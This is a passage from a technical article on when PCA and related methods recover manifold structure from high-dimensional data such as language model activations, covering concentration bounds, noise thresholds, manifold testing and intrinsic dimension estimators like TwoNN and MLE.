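$$\max_{i=1,\dots,n}\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{\sqrt p}\,Q\zeta_i - \varphi(Z_i)\right\rVert = O_P\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac np}\right)$$

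as $n$ and $p/n$ both grow. The symbol $O_P$ means that, with high probability, the error is at most a constant times the expression in brackets. The rotation is harmless because it preserves all distances.

The theorem limits the largest error, not just the average. If only the average error were small, a few points could still land far from the manifold, where they can bridge a gap between two clusters or fill in a hole. Limiting the largest error also guarantees that summaries of shape, such as those from persistent homology, converge to the right answer.

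The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the $n \times n$ table of inner products between data points, divided by $p$, determine the PCA scores, so both terms of the bound come from this table. On average, noise adds $\sigma^2$ to each diagonal entry. That raises all the eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, so PCA can work even when $\sigma$ is unknown. The $1/\sqrt n$ term arises because a finite sample only approximates averages over the whole latent space, and the $\sqrt{n/p}$ term because the inner products differ from their expected values.

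A rough count shows how a term of that size can appear. The table has $n^2$ entries, each with an error of about $1/\sqrt p$, so the errors have a combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) of at most about $n/\sqrt p$. The eigenvalues that carry signal grow in proportion to $n$, and the scores involve their square roots, so the combined error in the scores is about $(n/\sqrt p)/\sqrt n = \sqrt{n/p}$. If this error were spread evenly over the points, each point's error would be only about $1/\sqrt p$. The combined error therefore bounds the error at the worst point, but the bound may be very loose.

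### What the assumptions exclude

The PCA theorem assumes that the coordinate functions $X_1, X_2, \dots$ are independent. For any single pair of points, they can be weakly dependent. Whiteley and colleagues need full independence for the whole table because their proof uses a concentration inequality for random matrices, and they know of no suitable version for weakly dependent functions. PCA may still work under weak dependence, even though the proof doesn't cover it. Strong dependence is an obstacle to PCA itself, as in the earlier case where every coordinate was a copy of one function.

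The functions and the noise must also have bounded fourth moments, so that no coordinate can dominate. Suppose 4095 coordinates have standard deviation 1 and the remaining one has standard deviation 64. Since $64^2 = 4096$, that coordinate contributes about as much to the squared length of a typical point as all the others together. Distances between points would then largely reflect that one coordinate, with little averaging across coordinates.

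The correlation rank $r$ must also be finite and must not grow with $p$. Whiteley and colleagues consider this a mild condition, because polynomial kernels have finite rank and polynomials approximate smooth kernels well. But the Gaussian kernel in their simulated torus has infinite rank, so the theorem does not strictly apply to that example. They leave open whether a bound on the worst error also holds for kernels of infinite rank. The theorem also assumes that the analyst keeps exactly $r$ components, although $r$ is unknown in practice.

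Finally, the smallest positive eigenvalue of the kernel, $\lambda_r$, must stay above a fixed positive number as $p$ grows. Each linear dimension of the manifold then contributes at least a fixed amount to the average signal per coordinate, which requires new coordinates to keep adding signal along every dimension. If only ten coordinates respond to some aspect of the latent value, the matching eigenvalue is of order $10/p$, so as $p$ grows the theorem no longer guarantees that this direction can be distinguished from noise.

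The model also assumes that the latent values are independent, which is doubtful for successive words of a text or successive moments in a recording. *Sanna Passino and Heard's contribution to the Discussion* asks where the theory uses this assumption. It simulates 1,000 individuals moving along random paths on a torus for 30 time steps, observed through 50 coordinates with $\sigma = 0.01$, and runs one PCA on all 30,000 rows. Judging from plots of six paths, it reports that distances seem relatively well preserved. The test was easy because there was almost no noise. However, it had 600 times as many rows as coordinates, which is far outside the range of the PCA theorem.

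Inner products concentrate even when the latent values are held fixed, so this step doesn't require the latent values to be independent. Independence does help the sample cover the latent space. Thirty steps along a slow path cover less of it than thirty independent draws, so dependent data act like a smaller sample.

### Why needing more coordinates than samples is awkward

If $p = 4096$ and we ignore the unknown constant, the expression in the PCA bound is 0.25 for 64 activations, 0.53 for 1,000 and 15.6 for 1,000,000. If every $\varphi(z)$ has length 1, any two points of the manifold are at most 2 apart, so a bound of 15.6 is uninformative. Reducing $\sqrt{n/p}$ to 0.1 for a million activations would take 100 million coordinates.

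The bound is smallest at 64 activations and grows with every further activation. It is only an upper limit, so the actual error can be far smaller and need not grow with it. In the discussion of the paper, Wang asked how to estimate the kernel's geometry from finite samples. The PCA theorem offers little help for a language model, because researchers routinely have more activations than coordinates.

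### From $n$ to $\log n$

Sansford and colleagues get a much weaker requirement by assuming lighter tails and by working directly with inner products. Fix a latent value $z$ and imagine redrawing the random functions many times. The noise-free coordinates $X_1(z), \dots, X_p(z)$ then vary from draw to draw, with some $p \times p$ covariance matrix $\Sigma(z)$. The *ambient intrinsic dimension* is

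$$p_{\mathrm{int}}(z) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma(z)}{\lVert\Sigma(z)\rVert},$$

the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction. It equals $p$ if the coordinates are independent with equal variance, and 1 if they are all copies of one random number. If they are weighted sums of 20 random functions, it is at most 20.

The tool is the Hanson–Wright inequality, which dates from 1971 and limits how far quadratic expressions in independent random numbers, such as squared lengths, stray from their expected values. It applies to *sub-Gaussian* numbers, whose extreme values are at least as rare, up to constants, as those of a normal distribution. For a vector $x$ with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, built as a linear combination of such numbers, it implies

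$$\Pr\left(\left|\frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}-1\right|>t\right)\le 2\exp\left(-c\,p_{\mathrm{int}}\min(t^2,t)\right)$$

for some constant $c > 0$. The chance of a large error therefore falls exponentially with $p_{\mathrm{int}}$. Sansford and colleagues generalise the inequality to cover inner products between different data points, whose coordinates depend on each other because they share the same random functions.

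The logarithm comes from counting pairs. A cloud of $n$ points has about $n^2/2$ pairs, and the chance that at least one pair has an error above $t$ is at most the sum of the separate chances, roughly $n^2\exp(-c\,p_{\mathrm{int}}t^2)$ for small $t$. This is small once $p_{\mathrm{int}}t^2$ is a sufficiently large multiple of $\log n$. With $p_{\mathrm{int}}$ now standing for its smallest value over the sampled latent values, the result is

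$$\max_{i,j}\left|\frac{\langle Y_i,Y_j\rangle}{p}-\langle\varphi(Z_i),\varphi(Z_j)\rangle\right|\le\sigma^2+O_P\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{p_{\mathrm{int}}}}\right).$$

The $\sigma^2$ comes from pairing each point with itself. The random part of the error vanishes if $p_{\mathrm{int}}$ is much larger than $\log n$ and the average squared size of a coordinate stays bounded. Sansford and colleagues likewise conclude, in the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that features need not outnumber samples if the data contain enough meaningful variability.

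For $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, the natural logarithm is about 13.8, so the random error is, up to constants, 0.06 if $p_{\mathrm{int}} = 4096$ and 0.83 if $p_{\mathrm{int}} = 20$. Since $\varphi(z)$ has length 1, inner products on the manifold lie between −1 and 1. An error of 0.06 is small on that scale, but 0.83 is so large that the bound guarantees little. Sample size matters far less than dimension. Going from a thousand activations to a million doubles $\log n$ and multiplies the error by only 1.4. At $p_{\mathrm{int}} = 4096$, the expression would not reach 0.1 until $n$ was about $6\times10^{17}$.

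The result depends heavily on the assumption about tails. If we assume only bounded fourth moments, the bound on the probability of a large error for one pair shrinks only like $1/p$. The sum of these bounds over $n^2/2$ pairs is useful only if $p$ is much larger than $n^2$, which for a million activations means far more than a trillion coordinates. Sansford and colleagues note that weaker tail conditions would replace $\log n$ with something that grows faster. Their bound would be a poor fit for a layer that occasionally produces enormous values, even if its $p_{\mathrm{int}}$ were large.

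Their result also suggests that PCA can be more accurate than its theorem guarantees. Suppose every inner product is within $\varepsilon$ of its target, apart from the common $\sigma^2$ on the diagonal. These errors can shift the eigenvalues of the table of inner products by at most $n\varepsilon$, while the signal eigenvalues are roughly $n\lambda_r$ or larger. The possible tilt of the leading eigenvectors depends on the ratio of the two, about $\varepsilon/\lambda_r$, in which $n$ cancels. So if $r$ is finite and $\lambda_r$ isn't tiny, PCA should stay accurate on average over the points even when they far outnumber the coordinates.

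### The data do not reveal $p_{\mathrm{int}}$

$p_{\mathrm{int}}$ is calculated from $\Sigma(z)$, which describes how the coordinates would vary if the latent value stayed fixed and the functions changed. Dividing the total variance of a point cloud by the variance of its first principal component has the same form, but it does not estimate $p_{\mathrm{int}}$ because it uses the covariance of the point cloud. That covariance describes how activations vary with the latent value for a fixed set of functions.

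The four-term circle example from the previous section shows how much the answers can differ. Each coordinate has its own independent random weights and has variance 1 at any fixed angle, so $\Sigma(\theta)$ is the identity matrix, and with 4096 coordinates $p_{\mathrm{int}} = 4096$. The cloud varies mostly along four directions, each with variance about $4096/4 = 1024$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ the total variance is about 5120, so the calculation from the data gives 5. Anyone who used 5 would wrongly conclude that the bound was worthless, when it is close to its best.

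The opposite mistake is also possible. Pure noise spreads evenly over all 4096 coordinates, so a large enough sample gives a ratio near 4096 even though there is no manifold.

Estimating $\Sigma(z)$ directly would take many independent draws of the functions, but a trained network provides only one. Since $p_{\mathrm{int}}$ can't exceed $p$, 0.06 is the best case, up to constants, for a layer with 4096 coordinates and a million activations. Dependence among the coordinates makes this figure worse by an unknown amount.

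### What noise does to a loop

The $\sigma^2$ in the bound doesn't shrink as the dimension grows, and it affects methods that use distances. Suppose the manifold is a circle of radius 1 and the sample covers it densely. Persistent homology links points closer than a threshold, which it gradually raises. Without noise, the loop appears almost at once and fills in at a threshold of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$. In the limit of many coordinates, noise adds $2\sigma^2$ to every squared distance after division by $p$, so the loop appears at $\sqrt{2\sigma^2}$ and fills in at $\sqrt{3+2\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma = 1$ these thresholds are 1.41 and 2.24. With $\sigma = 3$ they are 4.24 and 4.58, so the loop persists over a range of only 0.34.

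Random errors can then hide the loop. If $\sigma = 3$ and the noise is Gaussian, the random error in each squared distance has a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.5 with 4096 coordinates and 2.5 to 3 with 100. The squared thresholds differ by 3, so the loop has a fair chance of surviving with 4096 coordinates and very little chance with 100.

*Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) reports a finding by Damrich, Berens and Kobak that persistent homology with Euclidean distances can become extremely sensitive to noise when data of low intrinsic dimension sit in a space of much higher dimension. This is compatible with what Sansford and colleagues prove, because the two results differ in what the extra coordinates contain. If the extra coordinates contain only noise, the total signal stays fixed while the total squared noise grows like $p\sigma^2$, so the average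 signal per coordinate falls to zero. Sansford and colleagues' positive result is for data in which each coordinate has some information about the latent value.

Projecting with PCA before measuring distances removes most of the constant $2\sigma^2$, provided PCA finds the right directions.

### An older threshold for finding directions

Statisticians had a sharp answer to when PCA finds the right directions long before the latent metric space model. They usually studied the *spiked covariance model*, in which each data point is a sum of a few fixed directions with random weights, plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. Let $\ell$ be the variance that the signal adds along one of these directions. When $n$ and $p$ are both large, PCA can detect the direction only if

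$$\ell > \sigma^2\sqrt{\frac pn}.$$

Below this threshold, the component that PCA returns is almost at right angles to the true direction.

Even pure noise has principal components in a finite sample. Its true variance is $\sigma^2$ in every direction, but the largest variance in the sample is about $\sigma^2(1+\sqrt{p/n})^2$. With $p=4096$ coordinates and $n=1{,}000$ samples, that is about $9\sigma^2$, so a weak signal direction is hard to distinguish from these chance directions. For a square $n\times n$ matrix, the same formula gives a largest noise singular value of about $2\sqrt n\,\sigma$. Donoho and Gavish discuss cutting off singular values at this level or slightly above it, such as at $2.01\sqrt n\,\sigma$, and point out that such cutoffs are specific to white noise and to one way of measuring error.

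At $p = 4096$, the signal variance a direction needs falls from about $2\sigma^2$ when $n = 1{,}000$ to $0.064\sigma^2$ when $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. Extra samples help here, whereas they weakened the guarantee in the PCA theorem.

The conflict disappears when the signal strength $\ell$ grows at least in proportion to $p$. Whiteley and colleagues show that the spiked model is a special case of theirs in which the coordinate functions are linear and each kernel eigenvalue is $\lambda = \ell/p$. They assume that $\lambda_r$ stays above a fixed positive number, which guarantees this growth. For a given $n$, the threshold grows only like $\sqrt p$, so $\ell$ eventually far exceeds it for every signal direction. Older results in which PCA fails as $p$ grows mostly concern signals that stay fixed or grow more slowly than $p$. For example, Johnstone and Lu showed in 2009 that PCA fails to recover the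 true directions if $\ell$ is constant and $p/n$ approaches a positive constant.

In the circle example, each signal direction has $\lambda = 1/4$, so $\ell = 1024$ when $p = 4096$. With $\sigma = 1$, this $\ell$ is about 500 times the threshold for 1,000 samples and 16,000 times the threshold for a million.

PCA can find roughly the right directions even when there is too much noise to place individual points accurately. By these margins, a million samples keep the four directions detectable until $\sigma$ reaches about 126, over a hundred times the typical size of the signal in a coordinate. After projection onto $r$ components and division by $\sqrt p$, the noise in each point has length about $\sigma\sqrt{r/p}$, which here is $\sigma/32$. At $\sigma = 126$ that is almost 4, while the whole manifold lies within 1 of the origin. PCA would find approximately the right subspace, but the projected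 points would form a blob with no visible loop. At $\sigma = 1$ the noise has length 0.03 and the loop is clearly visible.

Collecting more activations improves the estimated directions but doesn't reduce the noise in each point. Reducing that noise requires more informative coordinates or averaging many activations that share a latent value, as Gurnee and colleagues did for each character count. The noise left after projection also depends on the manifold's rank, the number of linear dimensions it spans. With $\sigma = 1$ and 4096 coordinates, projecting onto the span of a rank-1,000 manifold would leave noise of length 0.49, however low the manifold's intrinsic dimension.

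### Choosing the number of components

Since $r$ is unknown, the number of components to keep has to be estimated from the data. Keeping too few loses part of the manifold, and keeping too many retains extra noise. Whiteley and colleagues propose a procedure that balances these errors, and it gave the figure of 11 components for the photographs of the car.

They split the points into two halves, $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(2)}$. For each candidate number $\rho$, they project $Y^{(1)}$ onto its own leading $\rho$ principal components and leave $Y^{(2)}$ as it is. They then measure the *Wasserstein distance* between the two sets. This means pairing each point in one half with a different point in the other so as to make the squared distances between partners as small as possible in total. For halves of $m$ points each,

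$$W_2^2(A,B)=\min_\pi\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\lVert A_i-B_{\pi(i)}\rVert^2,$$

where $\pi$ runs over all possible pairings. They choose the $\rho$ that gives the smallest distance.

With too few components, the projected half lacks directions in which the other half varies, so partners are far apart. Components beyond $r$ add noise back to the projected half. This noise is independent of the noise in the other half and nearly at right angles to it when $p$ is large, so it increases the distance. The distance should therefore be smallest near $r$ components.

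Whiteley and colleagues tried the procedure on four simulated clouds of 500 points with 1,000 coordinates and $\sigma = 1$. In three of them the kernel had finite rank (6, 6 and 5), and the procedure chose a number of components close to the rank. In the fourth the rank was infinite, but the procedure still gave a finite number. The common "elbow" method, which looks for a bend in the plot of variances, chose far fewer components, and they advise against it for data of this kind. After projection, persistent homology found the correct number of holes in all four clouds, although in one it counted 116 separate pieces instead of one. PCA can therefore recover useful structure even when $p$ is only twice $n$.

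The chosen number of components is a compromise and need not equal the true rank. It increases as noise decreases, because weaker directions become worth keeping. The best number also depends on the task. In the two simulations where the theory predicts an isometry, path lengths were best preserved with close to the chosen number, while persistent homology worked best with fewer components. For the 265 temperature records, the procedure gave 36 components, although two coordinates are enough to locate a town on a map.

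The procedure has two drawbacks for large collections of activations. When $n$ is large relative to $p$, or the noise is low, the distance may keep falling as $\rho$ increases, which Whiteley and colleagues tend to take as a reason not to use PCA. The exact calculation can also take on the order of $n^2(p+n\log n)$ steps, or about $10^{19}$ for a million activations with 4096 coordinates, so they suggest using faster approximations or first using PCA to reduce the data to the largest number of components under consideration.

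### The conditions together

None of these error formulas contains the latent dimension $d$, so a manifold with $d = 50$ is as easy to project correctly as one with $d = 1$ if the rank, the eigenvalues and the noise are the same. But the points also have to lie close enough together to show the manifold's shape, and the number of points needed grows exponentially with $d$. A grid with spacing 0.1 takes about 10 points to cover a unit interval and about a million to cover a six-dimensional unit cube.

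| Quantity | What the results require | What fails otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level $\sigma$ | $\sigma^2\sqrt{p/n}$ below the signal variance $\ell$ in every direction, and $\sigma\sqrt{r/p}$ small compared with the manifold's features | PCA returns directions of pure noise, or finds the right subspace but blurs the points within it |
| Ambient intrinsic dimension $p_{\mathrm{int}}$ | Much larger than $\log n$ at every sampled latent value, with sub-Gaussian functions and noise | Inner products depend on accidents of a few functions, and the cloud can distort or collapse the manifold |
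| Correlation rank $r$ | For the PCA theorem, finite and bounded as $p$ grows, with $\lambda_r$ above a fixed positive number | PCA cuts off part of the manifold, and weak directions can disappear into the noise |
| Latent dimension $d$ | Small enough for $n$ points to cover the manifold | The points are too sparse to show its shape, even if PCA places each one correctly |
| Sample size $n$ | Large enough to cover the manifold and estimate its directions, but much smaller than $p$ for the PCA theorem, with $\log n$ much smaller than $p_{\mathrm{int}}$ for the inner-product theorem | Too few points leave gaps and spurious directions; too many void the guarantees, although PCA may still work |

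## How many samples does it take to detect a manifold and measure its dimension?

The concentration results assume that a manifold exists and give conditions for recovering its shape. They do not provide a test for one or a way to measure its dimension. In general, testing whether a manifold exists takes an extremely large number of samples. Measuring dimension takes few, but the standard methods return a number even when there is no manifold.

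### Testing for a manifold

Tests require a limit on how sharply the manifold can bend. This is usually a lower bound on the *reach*, the largest distance $\tau$ such that every point closer than $\tau$ to the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on the circle. Sharp bends make the reach small, and so do stretches that pass close to each other. A hairpin whose arms are 0.1 apart has a reach of at most 0.05, since a point midway between the arms has a nearest point on each.

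Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, describe a test for independent samples from an unknown distribution inside a ball of radius 1. The user chooses a dimension $d$, a maximum volume $V$ (length for a curve, area for a surface), a minimum reach $\tau$, a tolerated mean squared distance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the test returns a true statement from this pair:

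- Some $d$-dimensional manifold with volume at most $CV$ and reach at least $\tau/C$ has mean squared distance at most $C\varepsilon$ from the data distribution.
- No $d$-dimensional manifold with volume at most $V/C$ and reach at least $C\tau$ has mean squared distance at most $\varepsilon/C$ from it.

The constant $C$ depends only on $d$. In borderline cases both statements are true, and either answer is correct. The test needs a sample size of the order of

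$$n = \frac{N\ln^4(N/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad N = V\left(\frac{1}{\tau^d}+\frac{1}{(\varepsilon\tau)^{d/2}}\right).$$

$N$ is roughly the number of small patches needed to cover the manifold. Patches of width $\tau$ are small enough to resolve its bends, and patches of width $\sqrt{\varepsilon\tau}$ are flat to within about $\varepsilon$. The ambient dimension $p$ does not appear, and the result holds even when $p$ is infinite.

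The latent dimension $d$ appears as an exponent in $V/\tau^d$. If $V=1$ and $\tau=0.1$, this equals $10^d$, the number of points in a grid with 10 points per axis. That is 100 points for two dimensions, 10 billion for ten, and $10^{20}$ for twenty. A researcher can therefore hope to cover the manifold of a single concept with one or two latent dimensions. If all of a layer's activations lay near one manifold of dimension 20, no feasible sample would cover it at this resolution.

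Testing with a guarantee can take billions of samples even for a circle. For a circle of radius 0.5 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives $N\approx 51$ and $n\approx 2.7$ billion, apart from constants. That many samples suffice for any distribution, but particular data can need far fewer, as the 72 photographs of the car did. Fefferman and colleagues give the number of arithmetic operations as $\exp\left(C(V/\tau^d)\,n\ln(1/\tau)\right)$, and for this circle the exponent alone is about 12 billion times $C$. The result shows that a test exists and that high ambient dimension doesn't prevent it, but the test requires too much computation to run.

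The test also measures distance in the full space, where noisy activations are far from their manifold. In the earlier example with 4096 coordinates, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\varphi(z)$ of length 1, noise contributes a fifth of each activation's squared length. After we shrink the cloud to fit the unit ball, its mean squared distance is about 0.2 from the correct manifold and about 1 from a small loop around the origin that is unrelated to the data. So with $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $C\geq5$, the positive statement would be true of almost any data. Projecting with PCA first would reduce this problem.

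### Noise and fine detail

A related question is how accurately $n$ samples can locate a manifold that does exist. Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2012), in *Manifold estimation and singular deconvolution under Hausdorff loss*, measured the error by Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point of either set to the other set. They asked how small the best possible method can make this error on the least favourable manifold. The answer depends on the noise:

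| Noise | Best worst-case error, up to constants and minor factors | Improvement from 1,000 to 1,000,000 samples when $d=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $n^{-2/d}$ | about 1,000-fold |
| Bounded and perpendicular to the manifold | $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ | about 32-fold |
| Gaussian in every direction | Between $1/\log n$ and about $1/\sqrt{\log n}$ | between 1.4-fold and 2-fold |

The perpendicular case comes from an earlier paper by the same group. Stray points scattered uniformly through the space do much less harm than Gaussian noise. If they make up a fixed share of the sample, the error still shrinks like $n^{-2/d}$, up to logarithmic factors.

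Gaussian noise makes estimation so hard because it blurs away small features. Genovese and colleagues compare a circle with a copy that has ripples of height $h$. After blurring, the two distributions differ by only about $e^{-1/h}$, so telling them apart takes on the order of $e^{1/h}$ samples. With $n$ samples, no method can detect ripples lower than about $1/\log n$.

This result holds for a fixed number of coordinates and a fixed noise level. Adding informative coordinates reduces the noise relative to the manifold, so it reveals much more fine detail than adding activations does.

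Koulakis and Seibold (2026) checked the power laws on noise-free images in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*. They generated 64 × 64 pictures of simple shapes while varying up to four known factors: size, orientation and position along each axis. They fitted local flat patches to samples of different sizes and measured the largest distance from the true manifold to the fit. The error shrank at a rate closer to $n^{-1/d}$ than to $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, which is what theory predicts for flat patches. At a rate of $n^{-1/d}$, halving the error for a four-dimensional manifold takes 16 times as many images. Their method works only up to four or five dimensions, because it needs a dense grid of images.

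### A nearby manifold is not proof

Choi (2026) points out in *Manifold Hypothesis* that finding a smooth manifold close to the data does not show that the data's support, the set of noise-free values that can occur, is itself a manifold. For example, a circle with a spur 0.005 long lies within 0.005 of a plain circle, but it is not a manifold where the spur joins.

Choi gives a procedure for certifying the nearby manifold, which he calls a witness. The researcher measures each latent point at least twice, with independent Gaussian errors, and uses the differences between repeats to estimate the noise. The procedure then either abstains or issues a certificate that gives a lower bound on the witness's reach and an upper bound on its Hausdorff distance from the support. It issues a false certificate with probability at most $\delta$, which the researcher chooses.

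The certificate assumes that every part of the support has enough probability to show up in the sample, which the data cannot confirm. Without this assumption, the sample could miss a rare branch, and the procedure can certify only that most of the probability lies near the witness. No finite sample can prove that the support itself is a manifold, because that would require evidence of flatness at arbitrarily small scales. This limit matters less for describing a network than for testing the literal hypothesis, since a researcher may need only a curve that is accurate to a known tolerance.

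### Dimension from two neighbours

Without noise, finding the dimension is easier than finding the manifold. For compact manifolds with bounded curvature, the best method's worst-case probability of getting the dimension wrong falls exponentially as the number of samples $n$ grows, according to a 2019 theorem by Kim and colleagues cited by Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux.

A popular method is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point it uses only the distance $r_1$ to the nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to the second nearest. Suppose the points are spread evenly over a small, flat, $d$-dimensional patch. Given $r_2$, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. A ball of radius $r_2/m$ has a fraction $m^{-d}$ of that volume,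 so the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ satisfies

$$\Pr(\mu>m)=m^{-d},\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d=-\frac{\log(1-F(m))}{\log m},$$

where $F(m)$ is the probability that $\mu\leq m$. Facco and colleagues get the same formula from the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours. The density of the points cancels, so it may vary across the manifold as long as it is nearly constant within each small neighbourhood.

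To apply the formula, we sort the $n$ ratios and estimate $F$ at the $i$-th smallest as $i/n$. We then plot $-\log(1-F)$ against $\log\mu$ and fit a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the estimate of $d$. Suppose five points have ratios 1.10, 1.17, 1.35, 1.75 and 2.60. The largest has $F=1$, which makes the logarithm infinite, so we drop it. The others have $\log\mu$ of 0.10, 0.16, 0.30 and 0.56, and $-\log(1-F)$ of 0.22, 0.51, 0.92 and 1.61. The fitted slope is 2.9, so we estimate about three dimensions.

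With 2,500 points, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 for a swiss roll and 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces they joined to remove the edges. Their estimate for a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme values was only 6.05, because a few very large ratios dominated the fit. Discarding the largest 10% of the ratios raised this estimate to 22.16 and barely changed the others.

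*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut that uses only the median ratio, where $F=0.5$ and so $d=\log2/\log\mu$. A median of 1.41 means two dimensions, and 1.07 means ten. In high dimensions the ratios crowd just above 1, so tiny changes in the median noticeably change the estimate. For example, a median of 1.014 means 50 dimensions, but 1.017 means 41.

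The *maximum-likelihood estimator* (MLE), which Levina and Bickel proposed in 2004, uses $K$ neighbours of each point. If $r_\ell$ is the distance to the $\ell$-th neighbour and $R$ the distance to the $K$-th, the estimate at that point is

$$\hat d=\left[\frac1K\sum_{\ell=1}^K\log\frac{R}{r_\ell}\right]^{-1},$$

and averaging over the points gives an estimate for the cloud. The formula works because $\log(R/r)$ averages $1/d$ for points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $R$.

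### Noise at small scales

Noise has as many dimensions as the space it fills, and it dominates the distances between points that are close together. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a plane and added Gaussian noise in 20 other directions, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 or 0.0002. With random subsets of about 1,000 points, TwoNN correctly estimated the dimension as 2. With larger subsets the estimate rose above 2, because nearest neighbours were close enough for the noise to affect the distances between them. They recommend computing the estimate for subsets of many sizes and looking for a plateau.

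The effect can be drastic for activations with thousands of noisy coordinates. In the four-term circle example with 4096 coordinates, Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.5$ and 10,000 points, any two activations with nearly the same angle are about 45 units apart, and the noise makes this distance vary by about 1%. The distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours typically differ by about 0.3%, so the TwoNN estimate is roughly 300, although the manifold is a curve, with dimension 1.

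The same calculation gives an estimate of roughly 400 for pure noise in 4096 dimensions. So a TwoNN estimate far below $p$ is not evidence of a manifold, nor is a large estimate evidence against one. Projecting the circle data onto the right four components first would cap the estimate at about 4, but noise in those directions could still keep it above 1.

*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends TwoNN to ratios of distances to farther neighbours, which makes it more robust to noise and shows how the estimate changes with scale. *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates from Molecular Dynamics* (2026) instead models the error, fitting the estimates at many sample sizes with the true dimension plus a geometric correction that shrinks as $n$ grows and a separate noise term. Its test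 case is a five-dimensional cube with noise in 100 coordinates, sampled at between 100 and 100,000 points.

### Curvature at large scales

Larger neighbourhoods reduce the effect of noise, but the manifold is less flat within them. This matters most for *local PCA*, which applies PCA to each point's neighbourhood and counts the directions with substantial variance. In a neighbourhood of radius $s$, the variance along the manifold grows like $s^2$, while the variance that curvature adds in other directions grows like $s^4$. The variance from curvature is negligible when $s$ is small, but when $s$ is large, local PCA can count the extra directions and overestimate the dimension.

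For an arc of a circle of radius 1 that extends an angle $s$ (in radians) to each side of its midpoint, the variances along the tangent at the midpoint and perpendicular to it are about $s^2/3$ and $s^4/45$, so the second is about $s^2/15$ of the first. A common rule estimates dimension by counting the directions whose variance exceeds 5% of the largest. By that rule, the arc counts as two-dimensional once it extends more than about 50 degrees to each side.

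The direction of the error depends on the method. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux sampled 1,000 points from a five-dimensional sphere and varied the neighbourhood size from 5 to 750 points. As neighbourhoods grew, local PCA estimates rose and MLE estimates fell. Estimates from CA-PCA, a version of local PCA that corrects for curvature, stayed stable.

Noise and curvature together limit the range of usable scales. Neighbours must be further apart than the noise scale but much closer than the reach. If the noise is as large as the reach, no scale meets both conditions. In Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux's tests, changing a sphere's radius had no effect on the estimates when there was no noise, but with noise the estimates deteriorated faster on the smaller, more sharply curved sphere.

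### Too few samples in high dimensions

If $d$ is large, even the nearest neighbours are far away. In a 20-dimensional ball of radius 1, a smaller ball holding 1/500 of the volume has radius $500^{-1/20}\approx0.73$. So with 500 points, a typical nearest neighbour is about three-quarters of the ball's radius away, and no neighbourhood is really local. Many neighbourhoods extend past the edge, where there are no points, so more distant neighbours are scarcer than the formulas assume and the dimension estimates come out too low.

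*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) tested TwoNN and MLE on 5,000 points from balls of known dimension, with 20 datasets for each dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew with the true dimension. Changing the ambient dimension made little difference. An estimate for a complicated point cloud may therefore be low because the sample is too small, even if noise also raises it.

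### How the estimators compare

Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested their eight estimators on 18 artificial manifolds, drawing 100 random samples of 500 points and 100 of 2,000 points from each. They also tested them on three real datasets: 698 pictures of a sculpted face, 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, and 6,240 recordings of spoken letters. The face pictures have three known parameters, two for the camera and one for the light. For the other two datasets, the expected dimensions are only common estimates. The table gives some of their results. The sphere results are for samples of 500 points without noise.

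| Data | Expected dimension | TwoNN | MLE | Local PCA | CA-PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-dimensional sphere | 5 | 4.90 | 4.78 | 5.03 | 5.00 |
| 10-dimensional sphere | 10 | 9.17 | 8.25 | 10.10 | 10.21 |
| 20-dimensional sphere | 20 | 15.90 | 13.54 | 19.76 | 20.68 |
| Face pictures | 3 | 3.49 | 4.34 | 10.05 | 25.71 |
| Handwritten ones | 8–11 | 12.98 | 8.97 | 15.41 | 84.66 |
| Spoken letters | 16–22 | 9.11 | 14.29 | 34.44 | 54.22 |

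The methods that perform best on spheres perform worst on real data. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suggest that in real data many small variances add up and distort the estimates from PCA-based methods. TwoNN and MLE give different answers about whether the handwritten 1s or the spoken letters have the higher dimension. When Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux added noise with $\sigma=0.1$ to the artificial manifolds, the best methods deteriorated most, and larger samples did not help.

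Success on simple manifolds also transfers poorly in other benchmarks. *HomID* (Das, Iosue and Albert, 2025) tested six estimators on five families of manifolds that look the same at every point but bend more in some directions than in others, using up to 10,000 points and averaging over three random seeds. On four of the five families, all the methods did worse than on standard benchmarks. *Concentration bounds for intrinsic dimension estimation using Gaussian kernels* (2025) compared three kernel-based methods on four manifolds of two to four dimensions, with up to 10,000 points and noise levels from 0 to 0.5, and found that none was best in every case.

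A single estimate is thus weak evidence about a network's activations. The evidence is stronger if several methods agree over a range of scales and give clearly different answers for artificial noise with the same number of points and coordinates.

### The participation ratio and its correction

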